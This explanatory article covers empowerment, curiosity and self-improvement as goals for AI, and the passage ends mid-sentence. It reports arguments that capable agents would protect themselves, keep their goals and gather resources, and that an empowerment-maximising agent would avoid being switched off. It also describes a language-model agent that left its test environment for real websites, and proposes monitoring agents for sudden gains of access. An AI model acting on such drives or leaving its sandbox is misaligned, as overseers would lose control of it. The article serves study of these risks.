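# Empowerment, curiosity and self-improvement as goals for AI systems

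## What does it mean to make an AI's own capabilities its goal?

A capability-defined goal specifies what an agent should be able to do, know or become, rather than a particular outcome. Most goals that engineers give to artificial intelligence (AI) systems name an outcome, such as winning a game, delivering a parcel or writing an answer that people rate highly. Researchers have developed several alternatives that name a capability. Empowerment means keeping many options open, curiosity means learning as much as possible, and self-improvement means becoming better at whatever the system does. These ideas grew partly out of robotics and the study of animal behaviour, and they bear on a philosophical dispute about what very intelligent machines would pursue.

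### Agents, rewards and objectives

Engineers often describe goal-directed systems in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a system learns by trial and error. In the standard picture, which Murphy (2024) sets out in *Reinforcement Learning*, an agent (a robot, say, or a game-playing program) interacts with an environment. At each step the agent's policy, a rule that leads from its current state to an action, picks what to do. The environment responds with a new observation, and a reward function attaches a number to the action and the state in which the agent took it. The objective is the quantity that the best policy makes as large as possible. For Murphy this is the expected sum of rewards:

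$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $R$ is the reward function, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the possible random outcomes between the starting state $s_0$ and the last step $T$. Many versions also multiply a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that distant rewards count for less.

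Designers can specify what they want from the agent only through the reward $R$. As the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) puts it, "A reward signal defines the goal of the agent". $R$ can depend on the position on a chessboard, but it can also measure how much the agent has just learned, or how many places it could reach from where it stands. Formally, defining $R$ in either of these last two ways is enough to make capability the goal.

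In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib treats words like "goal" and "want" as metaphors when applied to AI. He notes that systems able to take complex courses of action to maximise an objective will act as if they had goals and beliefs, whether or not they "really" have any.

### Final and instrumental goals

A final goal (also called a terminal goal) is something that an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something that it pursues because it helps to reach another goal. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates the difference in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*. You want chocolate from the supermarket, so you put your car keys in your pocket. Then you hear on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there. You still want chocolate, but you take the keys out again because they no longer help you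 get it.

The same essay illustrates the distinction with numbers. A man must decide whether to give penicillin to his sister, who has pneumonia. His utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, gives 1 if she lives and 0 if she dies. He believes that she will live with probability 0.9 if she gets the drug and 0.3 if she does not. The expected utility of an action is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability given that action, which is 0.9 for giving penicillin and 0.3 for withholding it. Penicillin has no utility of its own in this calculation; it only affects the probabilities. If the man came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, he would try to keep it away from her, but his final goal would not change. For Yudkowsky, instrumental value is a shortcut in planning that a sensible planner drops wherever it stops working. Getting into a car is useful,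 for example, but nobody would tear off the door to do it.

Skills, knowledge and open options are usually means to some other goal. Making them an AI's final goal gives the system a reason to keep them after that other goal is gone, and perhaps to acquire ones it will never use.

### What would intelligent machines pursue?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks that nobody should count on a sufficiently intelligent machine coming to value knowledge or self-development without being built to. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. A machine could be very good at all three and use that skill only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He warns against assuming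 that such a machine would share human values such as scientific curiosity.

Part of the support for the orthogonality thesis comes from David Hume, who thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, learning more facts will not alone give a machine new final goals. But the thesis could hold even if certain beliefs do motivate by themselves, because an agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override them, or might become highly intelligent without forming them. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated motives, and a mind that can modify itself and has an urgent desire to be stupid "might not remain intelligent for very long". The second exception involves a goal of reducing one's own capabilities, and it shows that intelligence and motivation do interact when an agent's goals concern its own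 abilities.

The companion claim, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals tend to share certain instrumental goals, because these help with almost anything. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had made a similar argument a few years earlier. His *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published in conference proceedings in 2008) derives a set of "drives" for advanced AI systems of any design, meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom dislikes the word because it suggests a psychological urge, and few people feel a drive to file their tax return even though filing it is useful. But his own list overlaps heavily with Omohundro's. Omohundro's favourite example is a robot built to play chess.

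| Drive in Omohundro | Why a chess robot would have it | Nearest item in Bostrom |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | Better algorithms mean better chess from then on | Cognitive enhancement, technological perfection |
| Rationality | Inconsistent preferences waste resources | Cognitive enhancement |
| Keeping its utility function | A robot that also cares about checkers plays less chess | Goal-content integrity |
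| Keeping its measure of utility honest | Tampering with the win counter wins no games | No separate item |
| Self-protection | A robot that is off plays no chess | Self-preservation |
| Acquiring resources and using them efficiently | Space, time, energy and matter help with nearly any goal | Resource acquisition, technological perfection |

Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a short lecture, explains why an AI system would value self-improvement. A powerful system can change its own software and hardware, and such a change affects every action that comes after it. A chess program that makes its algorithms more efficient, or learns faster, will perform better from then on, so a system that ranks actions by their effect on its goal will rank this one very high. Self-modification is risky for the same reason. If a change subtly alters the goal, the whole future goes badly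 by the standards of the system's current goal. Omohundro infers that a system would want a detailed model of itself and an explicit statement of its goals before modifying itself.

Omohundro also thinks the system would try to remove inconsistencies in its preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, spending time and energy without ending up better off by their own standards. He considers it nearly hopeless to forbid self-improvement, because a system that cannot edit its own code might build a second agent to do the computation, or add a new layer of software on top and improve that.

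The strength of this argument depends on the resources self-improvement takes and on how long the agent pursues its goal. Bostrom, the more guarded of the two, notes that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for its own intelligence, and that information has no instrumental value if it will never affect a decision. Intelligence can also stop being useful, as it does for the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. Bostrom does expect an agent to value cognitive enhancement very highly in at least one special case, when it has fairly unbounded goals and is in a position to become the first superintelligence. More recent critics go further. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines both informal arguments and mathematical theorems and concludes that none establishes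 convergence in a form strong enough to support fears of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI. Salib rejects the prediction about self-improvement in his title.

Even if Omohundro is right on every point, the drives he describes are all instrumental. The chess robot improves itself to play better chess. A designer who adopts a capability-defined final goal takes an item from the left-hand column of the table and has the AI pursue it for its own sake, rather than to serve another goal such as chess.

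### Entropy and mutual information

To turn "having options" or "learning something" into numbers, researchers borrow two measures from information theory, which the mathematician Claude Shannon founded in 1948. Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is before anyone observes it. For a quantity $X$ that takes each value $x$ with probability $p(x)$,

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x),$$

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of exactly 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 70% of the time has about 0.88 bits, and a coin with two heads has none.

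Mutual information measures how many bits knowing one quantity tells you about another, on average:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|X).$$

The last term, the conditional entropy, is the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains for someone who knows $X$. Suppose Ann lays a coin on a table, heads or tails with equal chance, and Ben reads it. Let $X$ be Ann's choice and $Y$ be Ben's reading. If Ben always reads the coin correctly, the mutual information is 1 bit. If he gets it wrong one time in ten, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the mutual information is about 0.53 bits. If somebody tosses the coin before Ben looks, his reading doesn't depend on Ann's choice and the mutual information is zero.

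The mutual information is also zero if Ben sees perfectly but Ann always picks heads, since Ben already knows what she will pick. Ann could still have sent him a full bit by choosing differently. Empowerment measures what an agent could do in this sense, whatever it actually does. It is the largest mutual information between the agent's actions and what it later observes, over all the ways the agent could choose its actions.

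These measures depend only on probabilities, so what the coin stands for doesn't affect them. If heads launches a missile and tails leaves it in its silo, the number of bits is the same as before.

### Why anyone would choose such a goal

Making an AI's own capabilities its goal is appealing partly because the alternative, giving it human values, is hard. People cannot simply list what they value. Someone who wants to ban guns to reduce crime may need a moment to notice that reducing crime is itself a means of protecting human lives and happiness. Yudkowsky describes attempts to find one's own final values as "error-prone projects of cognitive archaeology". Bostrom writes that an AI with a simple goal would be easier to create than one with human-like values.

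The difficulty arises even in narrow tasks. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) reports that hand-shaped rewards often cause unexpected errors and usually require expert knowledge. If a robot has to find its way through a building, a designer who wants to reward each step in the right direction must be able to compute the shortest path, which is the problem the robot was supposed to solve.

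Having options seems useful whatever one values. *Empowerment*, an introduction to the subject by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), opens by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not. Most people would rather own one, even with no bottle to open, and without first working through their possible futures with and without it. Most would also rather be rich than poor, healthy than sick and free than imprisoned. According to Salge and colleagues, these preferences have preparedness in common. They want a measure of preparedness that an agent can compute from its local surroundings and that takes the same form for every agent, so that it covers money in a bank account, social status among chimpanzees and the sugar around a bacterium.

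People like having a corkscrew because they may need it, which makes its value instrumental. The example therefore supports empowerment as a goal in itself less than it might seem to. Salge and colleagues offer empowerment as a proxy, which in living things is a proxy for survival and reproduction. They also note that an agent that maximises empowerment will not seek out the state its designer wants it to reach if that state is not a highly empowered one.

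### Three uses, and two kinds of beneficiary

A capability-defined goal can do quite different jobs, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

Engineers most often use curiosity and empowerment as training aids. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent earns a reward only when it finds an object or reaches the exit of a room. An agent that moves mostly at random may never get that far, so it has nothing to learn from. Designers can then add an intrinsic reward, which is computed from the agent's own learning or control rather than from success at an outside task. Aubret and colleagues illustrate the difference with a student who does mathematics homework out of interest and a classmate who does it for the grade. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) develops an approximation of empowerment for settings of this kind.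 Designers still judge the training by success at the outside task, and use curiosity or empowerment only to get the agent to the point where it can start to learn.

A finished system with a capability-defined final goal has no such task. This is closer to the aim of Salge and colleagues, who look for ways to let artificial agents decide what to do without a specific task designed into them. Their successes include balancing a pole and finding central positions in a maze. In these small, closed worlds, the stable or well-connected state happens to be one people would also choose, so we can learn little from them about a system that could gain options in ways that harm someone else.

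Some writers treat capability as a source of moral value. Waser (2014), in *Implementing a Safe "Seed" Self*, starts from a list of instrumental sub-goals much like Omohundro's, including self-improvement, rationality and self-protection, and adds community and reproduction. He takes these to be the source of human values, and proposes to judge an action by how it affects other individuals' fulfilment of the same sub-goals. This is a claim about what is good, and no training result could confirm it. A curiosity reward may speed up learning whether or not knowledge is worth having for its own sake. A philosopher might also hold that knowledge is good in itself and still refuse to build a machine that pursues nothing else.

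Waser's proposal also moves from the agent's own capability to that of others, a distinction that applies to every use of capability as a goal. If a robot holds the only key to an apartment building, keeping it gives the robot more control over what happens there and the residents less. A robot that maximises its own options therefore has a reason to keep the key. It would have a reason to hand the key over if its goal were human empowerment, meaning people's ability to affect the world. The two goals can use the same formula, with the residents' actions in place of the robot's.

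## What is empowerment, and what does an agent that maximises it do?

Empowerment measures how much an agent could influence what it will later observe. The computer scientists Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*. Death gives an evolving population very sparse feedback about which behaviour works, and they suspected that a general-purpose drive could help animals survive where evolution has not yet supplied a specific one. They also drew on the board game Othello, in which a player should, other things being equal, prefer positions that leave more moves open.

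Counting moves isn't enough to measure a robot's control, though, because a hundred buttons that all do the same thing give it no control over anything. Klyubin and colleagues therefore treated the agent's body and surroundings as a communication channel, where the actions are the message sent and the later observation is the message received. They summarise the resulting rule of behaviour as "everything else being equal, keep your options open".

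### The definition

The empowerment of an agent in state $s$, looking $n$ steps ahead, is

$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n; S_{t+n} \mid s).$$

$A^n$ is the sequence of $n$ actions the agent takes from time $t$, where $n$ is called the horizon, and $S_{t+n}$ is what its sensors register after the last action. $I$ is the mutual information between the two, given that the agent starts in $s$. The maximum is taken over all choices of $p(a^n)$, which assigns a probability to every possible action sequence, while the way the world responds to each sequence stays fixed. Information theorists call this maximum the channel capacity.

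Because empowerment is a maximum, it doesn't depend on the agent's habits, such as Ann's habit of always picking heads. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) compare this to removing an agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains. Empowerment depends on that shell and where it is.

The agent uses the distribution that achieves the maximum only to calculate how good a state is. It does not draw its actions from that distribution, and it never has to carry out the sequences it considered. In the simplest design, it calculates the empowerment of each state that its next action could lead to, takes the action with the highest result, and repeats this at every step.

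### A worked example

A robot in a corridor five cells long can move left, stay or move right, and it stays where it is if it hits a wall. Its sensor reports which cell it is in. Because nothing is random, the robot's actions determine its later position, and the mutual information is largest when all the cells it can reach are equally likely. Empowerment is then the base-2 logarithm of the number of reachable cells. From the middle, the robot can reach three cells in one step, which gives $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits. At either end, moving into the wall has the same result as staying, so the robot can reach only two cells and its empowerment is 1 bit.

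| Horizon | End cell | Cell next to the end | Middle cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1 bit | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits |
| 2 steps | 1.58 bits | 2 bits | 2.32 bits |
| 3 steps | 2 bits | 2.32 bits | 2.32 bits |
| 4 steps | 2.32 bits | 2.32 bits | 2.32 bits |

With a horizon of one step, the robot has a reason to leave the end cell but no reason to go further than the next one. With two steps, it heads for the middle. With four steps, it can get from any cell to any other, so all the scores are equal and it has no reason to move.

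The end cell also shows why the maximum matters. If the robot picks its three actions with equal probability, it stays put two times out of three, and its next position gives only 0.92 bits of information about its action. It has to go right half the time to reach the full bit. Mohamed and Rezende derive the general rule for deterministic worlds in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015), which is to weight each action sequence inversely to the number of sequences that end in the same state.

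The robot might instead have only two actions, left and right, and faulty wiring that swaps their effects 10% of the time. It can still reach two cells, but someone who sees where it ended up can no longer be sure which action it chose. Its empowerment is 0.53 bits, the same as for Ben's misread coin. If the wiring swaps the actions half the time, empowerment is zero, even though the robot can still end up in either cell. If the wiring swaps them every time, empowerment returns to the full bit, because an observer can again work out the action from where the robot ended up.

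Empowerment therefore needs both variety and control, as Kiefer (2025) points out in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*. Mutual information is the entropy of the outcomes, which grows with their variety, minus the uncertainty about them that remains once the actions are known.

### What the designer chooses

The designer chooses the horizon, the list of actions and the sensors, and changing any of them can change which state scores highest. Suppose someone installs two lamps at the left end of the corridor, each with a switch that the robot can flip from the end cell, and extends the robot's sensor to report the lamps. In one step from that cell, the robot can now stay, go right, flip the first lamp or flip the second. These four outcomes give 2 bits, compared with 1.58 bits in the middle of the corridor, so a robot in the neighbouring cell moves to the end cell and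 stays there. If the designer stops the sensor from reporting the lamps, the end cell's score returns to 1 bit.

Klyubin and colleagues made a similar comparison on an infinite square grid, where an agent can move in four directions or do nothing. Without obstacles, it can reach $2n^2+2n+1$ cells in $n$ steps. For five steps that is 61 cells, which gives an empowerment of 5.93 bits wherever the agent starts. An immovable box blocks some paths and lowers empowerment nearby, to 5.86 bits at worst. A box that the agent can push raises empowerment to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can also choose where the box ends up. But if the agent senses only its own position, a pushable box leaves empowerment at 5.93 bits everywhere.

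Whether two actions count as one option or two also depends on the agent's sensors. You can turn the page of a book with your left hand or your right. The result is the same if you look only at which page is open, but different if you can feel your hands move. In a companion paper, *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control*, the three Hertfordshire researchers count two actions as different options only if they lead to different readings on the agent's own sensors. They also consider changing the sensors to suit the agent. If each sensor uses resources, selection for empowerment would remove the eyes of an animal that lives in total darkness. It would keep them if the animal could produce a flash of light, even if the flash was of no use.

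Measuring empowerment over too short a horizon can miss control altogether. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) gives a minimal example. An agent presses one of two buttons, then presses one again, and a display shows whether the two presses differed, but only after the second press. Neither press alone gives any information about the display, so the one-step scores add up to zero. The two presses together determine the display, so the two-step score is 1 bit.

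### How to compute it

In a small world without randomness, a program can try every action sequence and count the different outcomes. If there is noise, the usual method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which starts with some distribution over action sequences and repeatedly shifts weight towards those whose outcomes differ most from the average, until the information between actions and outcomes stops increasing. Both methods soon become infeasible as problems get larger. An agent with 12 actions and a horizon of 15 steps has about 15 quadrillion possible sequences. The number of states can grow just as fast. A black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels has $2^{400}$ possible values.

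One solution is to estimate empowerment by sampling. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) draw 1,000 random action sequences and count how many different places they lead to. This underestimates empowerment because it misses places that few sequences reach. They think the error is partly useful, because it favours states from which the agent can reach the same places in several ways, and such options are harder to lose.

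Mohamed and Rezende found a method that also works for images. They write the mutual information the other way round, as the uncertainty about the actions beforehand minus the uncertainty that remains for someone who sees where the agent ended up. The second quantity depends on the probability of each action sequence given its outcome, which is generally unknown. They train a neural network $q$ to guess the actions from the start state $s$ and the end state $s'$, and use its guesses instead:

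$$I(A; S' \mid s) \;\ge\; H(A \mid s) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log q(A \mid S', s)\right].$$

This is a lower bound because bad guesses can only reduce the right-hand side. Suppose the robot at the left end of the corridor goes right half the time, and goes left or stays a quarter of the time each. The uncertainty about its action is 1.5 bits. If the robot has moved, a perfect guesser assigns 100% to "right". If it hasn't, the guesser assigns 50% each to "left" and "stay", which leaves one bit of uncertainty. This happens half the time, so the average remaining uncertainty is half a bit, and the bound gives the correct value of 1 bit. A badly trained guesser that assigns 90% to "left" whenever the robot hasn't moved would give only 0.63 bits.

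Training alternates between improving the guesser on the agent's own experience and adjusting the distribution over actions to raise the bound. The method needs no model of how the environment works. Mohamed and Rezende compared it, working from pixels alone, with the exact calculation at a horizon of five steps, in rooms small enough for the exact calculation to be possible (at most 400 states). Under both methods, empowerment peaked at the centre of a large room, at the centre of a cross-shaped room, and near the doors between two rooms. In the two-room case the values correlated at 1.00, with an $R^2$ of 0.90. For an agent that simply moves towards higher empowerment, the position of the peak matters more than its exact height.

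Empowerment can be infinite when actions are continuous. If a motor can take any setting and a sensor can read the result with perfect precision, a single action can carry unlimited information. To avoid this, Belikov recommends limiting the range of the actions and adding some noise.

Effective empowerment is easier to compute than empowerment because it doesn't require a search for the best distribution over actions. It is the mutual information between an agent's actions and later states under the policy the agent actually follows, so it can never exceed the empowerment of the same state over the same horizon. Researchers can estimate it from records of ordinary behaviour. However, it depends on the agent's habits as well as on what the agent could do. A robot that always goes right has an effective empowerment of zero in every cell of the corridor, however many cells it could reach.

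### Poles, mazes and blocks

A popular test is a pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it directly. In *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023), the motor can apply at most 1 newton metre of torque, and the agent gets no reward for an upright pendulum. The agent swings the pendulum back and forth for 10 to 13 seconds, depending on the version of empowerment, until it has enough energy to reach the top, then holds it there with very small torques. *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment* (2017) describes the same swing-up with a variational method that handles continuous states and actions.

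The agent balances the pendulum upright without being told to, because its choices have their greatest effect there, where a slight push decides which way the pendulum falls. This behaviour depends largely on the motor being weak. An agent with unlimited torque could force the pendulum into any position from anywhere, so it would not need to balance it at the top.

Klyubin and colleagues calculated the empowerment of every cell in a 10 by 10 maze. Over one step, it ranges from 1 bit in cells with a single way out to 2.32 bits in cells where all four directions are open. Over ten steps, it ranges from 4.50 to 6.41 bits, and cells with a short average route to the rest of the maze tend to score higher. An agent that moves towards higher scores will therefore leave a dead end and settle somewhere central. To add a predator, they suggest treating all actions of a dead agent as having the same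 effect. A dead agent then has zero empowerment, so an agent that maximises empowerment has a reason to avoid being eaten even though nobody has set a penalty for it. Being switched off would lower its empowerment in the same way.

Salge and colleagues let an agent rebuild its surroundings, in a three-dimensional world of blocks inspired by the game *Minecraft*. The agent can walk, pick up one block at a time, put it down or destroy it. At every turn it estimates, for each of its possible actions, how many different locations it could reach in the 15 steps that follow, and takes the action with the highest estimate. The authors ran the same program with three different bodies in a small world, three blocks by three, with five layers of earth at the bottom:

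- An agent that can climb one block at a time usually dug down and used the blocks to build something like a staircase, which gave it access to the upper levels.
- An agent that can fly, and for which earth is only an obstacle, cleared out the central column and often left the corners standing.
- An agent that can neither climb nor fly mostly stayed where it was.

You could tell from the finished world how its builder moved. For the first two bodies, each world also suited its builder better than it suited the other body.

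The third agent stayed put because it could never get out of a hole once it had dug one and gone in. The holes it could dig still counted among its options, so its score included many places it would never go. Salge and colleagues mention a variant, "sustainable empowerment", which counts only states from which the agent could return.

In a second experiment, a stream of lava cut the agent off from the larger part of its world. Within 50 turns, the agent usually took a block from a safe distance, placed it over the stream and crossed. It had no goal of reaching the other side and looked only one action ahead for a better state, but each stage happened to raise the number of places it could reach within 15 steps. When the lava started above ground and spread, runs of the same program that differed only in their random sampling ended with an island, a system of tunnels or a dam. In all of these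 experiments the agent had a perfect model of its world, including how lava flows, so they show what empowerment rewards, not how an agent might learn to get it.

How much an empowerment reward helps an agent learn an outside task depends on the task. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* compares three agents on grid worlds that give a single reward at the end. One agent received only that reward, one also received a reward for observations that were hard to compress (a simple form of curiosity), and one also received a reward modelled on one-step empowerment. Each agent had ten training runs per task, and a run that never succeeded counted as taking ten million steps.

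| Task | No extra reward | Curiosity | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk through three rooms | 6.7 million steps | 0.33 million | 0.67 million |
| Find a key and unlock a door | 2.8 million | 1.2 million | 2.7 million |
| Fetch a key from one room to open another | 0.25 million | 0.28 million | 0.21 million |

In the first task, both extra rewards helped a lot, and curiosity helped more. In the second, the differences were not statistically significant over all ten runs. In the third, empowerment did best, but by a small margin.

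### Settling down or moving about

An agent that has found the most empowered state nearby has no reason to leave it. Ramírez-Ruiz, Moreno-Bote and colleagues consider this a defect in a theory of behaviour, since animals keep moving and vary what they do. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose the maximum occupancy principle instead. Their agent maximises the variety of the paths that it will take through actions and states:

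$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\alpha\, H(A \mid s_t) + \beta\, H(S' \mid s_t, a_t)\big)\right].$$

The first entropy measures how unpredictably the agent chooses its actions, and the second measures how unpredictably the world responds. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the importance of each, and $\gamma$ discounts the future. The agent avoids death because a dead agent has only one action available forever and so gains no further entropy.

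In one experiment, each kind of agent controlled a cart with a hinged pole and failed if the pole tilted by more than 36 degrees. The empowerment agent kept the pole close to upright with constant small corrections. The occupancy agent swung it from side to side through a wide range of angles, which the paper calls dancing. In a grid world where agents must eat to keep moving, the empowerment agent went back and forth between the middle of a room and the food. The occupancy agent roamed through all four rooms, but when its energy was low it went straight to the food with little or no variation.

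As expected, an agent built to maximise variety shows more of it, but the empowerment agent is the better choice for balancing a pole. The empowerment agents in this comparison also looked only for the best state they could reach with their next move. Mohamed and Rezende suggest that an agent could instead maximise its long-run empowerment, and such an agent might at least travel further to find a good position.

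The two principles differ more fundamentally over chance. The uncertainty that remains once the action is known lowers an agent's empowerment, but raises its score under the occupancy principle if $\beta$ is above zero. When Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made one room noisy, so that agents in it jumped to random neighbouring cells whatever they did, a higher $\beta$ drew the occupancy agent towards that room. Giving more weight to the future weakened the attraction, because an agent that cannot control its movements cannot count on reaching food. An empowerment agent would avoid the noisy room. Salge and colleagues note that it may also avoid places it hasn't yet learned to predict, because they look like noise to it. Exploring such a place could raise its empowerment later, but the formula doesn't directly reward exploration.

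Kiefer doubts that variety alone explains the purposeful behaviour of occupancy agents. He argues that this behaviour depends on a survival constraint hidden in how the designer divides the world into states and actions. For example, the cart's agent keeps its pole within 36 degrees because the designer decided that the agent can no longer act once the pole reaches that angle.

Belikov expects empowerment agents to get stuck on toys. A switch with many settings is easy to control and gives immediate, predictable results, so an agent may keep flipping it indefinitely, like the corridor robot with its lamps. An agent with a notebook might fill it with random symbols, because it can later read back exactly what it wrote. Two agents that reliably answer each other's messages can both score highly even if the messages mean nothing.

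He thinks the agent's design probably can't solve this, so he looks for a solution in the environment. If every action uses energy, and an agent low on energy loses control of its movements, it has to leave the toy from time to time to recharge. His research agenda includes three planned experiments, none of which has results yet. The first would test this idea in a world with scarce resources. The second would give each member of a network of agents its own intrinsic reward, and the third would let an agent practise moving before it receives any goals.

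### Measuring language-model agents

Some recent work uses empowerment to measure agents rather than as a goal for them. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, use it to distinguish models with no, intermediate and high agency in a T-shaped maze. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, use a method called EELMA to apply the idea to language models that browse websites and use software tools. The models were not trained to seek empowerment, and the researchers recorded their behaviour on ordinary tasks.

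EELMA estimates effective empowerment, averaged over the states that the agent passes through. For each action, it samples a later state, with nearer ones more likely. The main difficulty is that text can describe the same state in many ways. "The agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" mean the same thing, but a program that counts distinct observations would count them as two states. EELMA therefore first uses a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then learns to pick out the true later observation from decoys taken from other runs, once using only the present observation and once using the agent's action as well. The estimate is higher the more the action improves these picks.

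Earlier work gives a mathematical reason to expect a link between effective empowerment and ability. If rewards are spread evenly over all states, effective empowerment sets a lower bound on the average reward an agent will collect. Rewards in real tasks aren't spread evenly, so Song and colleagues treat the link as a hypothesis to test. They also need the agents to pursue many different goals, because an agent that always did the same thing in the same situation would score zero, however competent it was.

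EELMA was first tested on two text games whose correct values can be calculated: moving around a small grid with boxes, and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods. The rank correlation between estimated and correct values was 0.80 to 0.94. When the observations were rephrased in varied language, direct counting was off by 0.30 bits in the grid and 0.44 in the puzzle, compared with 0.05 and 0.13 for EELMA. When the models did not reason step by step before acting, effective empowerment in the grid fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01, and performance fell too.

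On WebArena, a set of realistic browsing tasks, the researchers compared GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and a Qwen model. Effective empowerment correlated strongly with task reward on three of the four kinds of website, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. But the comparison covered only four models, and pooling all the WebArena results gave a correlation of 0.39. Simple measures of how varied an agent's behaviour is did worse, with correlations of at most 0.16. On τ-bench, which tests customer service with software tools, the pooled correlation for empowerment was 0.71.

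One exception was the shopping site, where there was no relationship, perhaps because the hard part was reasoning about prices rather than getting around. On a copy of the forum Reddit, the Qwen model did badly at its tasks but scored high on empowerment. In 40% of its runs it had left the test environment for external websites such as the real Reddit, where it could reach many new pages unrelated to its task. In the retail part of τ-bench, where all the models failed nearly every task, the smallest ones scored highest. They made up many kinds of invalid commands and got a different error message for each, which formally counts as influence over future observations.

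The most interesting result for safety comes from a shopping administration site where the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and use them to log in. GPT-4o, with a memory of one step, succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Typing a valid password scored 0.15 bits on average, and typing an invalid one scored −0.11. (True mutual information is never negative, so the negative score is an approximation error.) The difference for usernames was not statistically significant, which makes sense because a username gives no access without its password. Song and colleagues suggest monitoring agents for such jumps to detect when they gain access to something important, without having to list every such case in advance.

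## What is curiosity in a machine, and where does it lead?

In machine learning, curiosity is an intrinsic reward for learning from observations. A curious agent seeks out places it cannot yet predict, which an agent that maximises empowerment may avoid. Researchers measure the learning by how wrong the agent's predictions were, how much its beliefs changed, or how much it can now shorten its description of what it has seen. These measures often reward the same action, but they differ when there is nothing to learn, and agents can game them in different ways.

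### How to reward learning

The simplest reward is prediction error. In 1990 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a system in which one part predicts the next observation from everything seen and done so far, while another part chooses the actions. The reward grows with the predictor's error, for example with the squared distance between the predicted observation $\hat{x}_t$ and the actual one $x_t$:

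$$r_t = \lVert \hat{x}_t - x_t \rVert^2.$$

The agent looks for situations its predictor handles badly. The predictor trains on them, its error shrinks, and the agent moves on. In a later paper, *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber (2008) calls this approach optimistic because it assumes the predictor will improve wherever its error is high.

Later systems changed what the agent has to predict. In a well-known 2017 version by Deepak Pathak and colleagues, the agent predicts a summary $\phi$ of the next image rather than the raw image. A neural network learns to produce these summaries by guessing, from two successive images, which action the agent took between them, so the summaries tend to leave out things unrelated to the agent's actions, such as leaves moving in the wind. The reward is the error in predicting the next summary, $\lVert \hat{\phi}(x_{t+1}) - \phi(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2$.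 In random network distillation, from 2018, a network $f$ with fixed random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network $\hat{f}$ learns to reproduce the list. The reward $\lVert \hat{f}(x) - f(x) \rVert^2$ is small for observations like those $\hat{f}$ has trained on and large for unfamiliar ones, so it measures novelty.

Information gain measures the change in the agent's beliefs. Suppose the agent has several hypotheses $\nu$ about how its world works and gives each a probability $w(\nu \mid h)$ based on its history $h$. When a new observation extends the history to $h'$, the reward is

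$$r = \sum_\nu w(\nu \mid h') \log_2 \frac{w(\nu \mid h')}{w(\nu \mid h)}.$$

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new beliefs from the old. If an agent thinks a door is equally likely to be locked or unlocked, trying the handle gives 1 bit the first time and nothing the second.

Before acting, the agent can calculate how much it should learn from each action on average, which is the mutual information between the hypotheses and the next observation. Empowerment applies the same measure to actions and later observations, so it measures how much the agent can influence what happens.

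Schmidhuber and colleagues used information gain as a curiosity reward in 1995. Ten years later Pierre Baldi and Laurent Itti called it "Bayesian surprise" and found that it explained some patterns of human visual attention better than earlier accounts. Information gain is also part of active inference, a theory of perception and action. Kiefer explains that, in this theory, an agent weighs the information it expects to gain against the observations it prefers.

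Schmidhuber's own preferred measure is compression progress. A compressor is a program that reproduces the agent's whole history from a shorter description, and any regularity in the history can shorten it. Newton's law of gravity, for example, takes few symbols to write down and saves a great many in describing falling apples. If $C(p, h)$ is the number of bits that compressor $p$ needs for history $h$, the reward at step $t+1$ is

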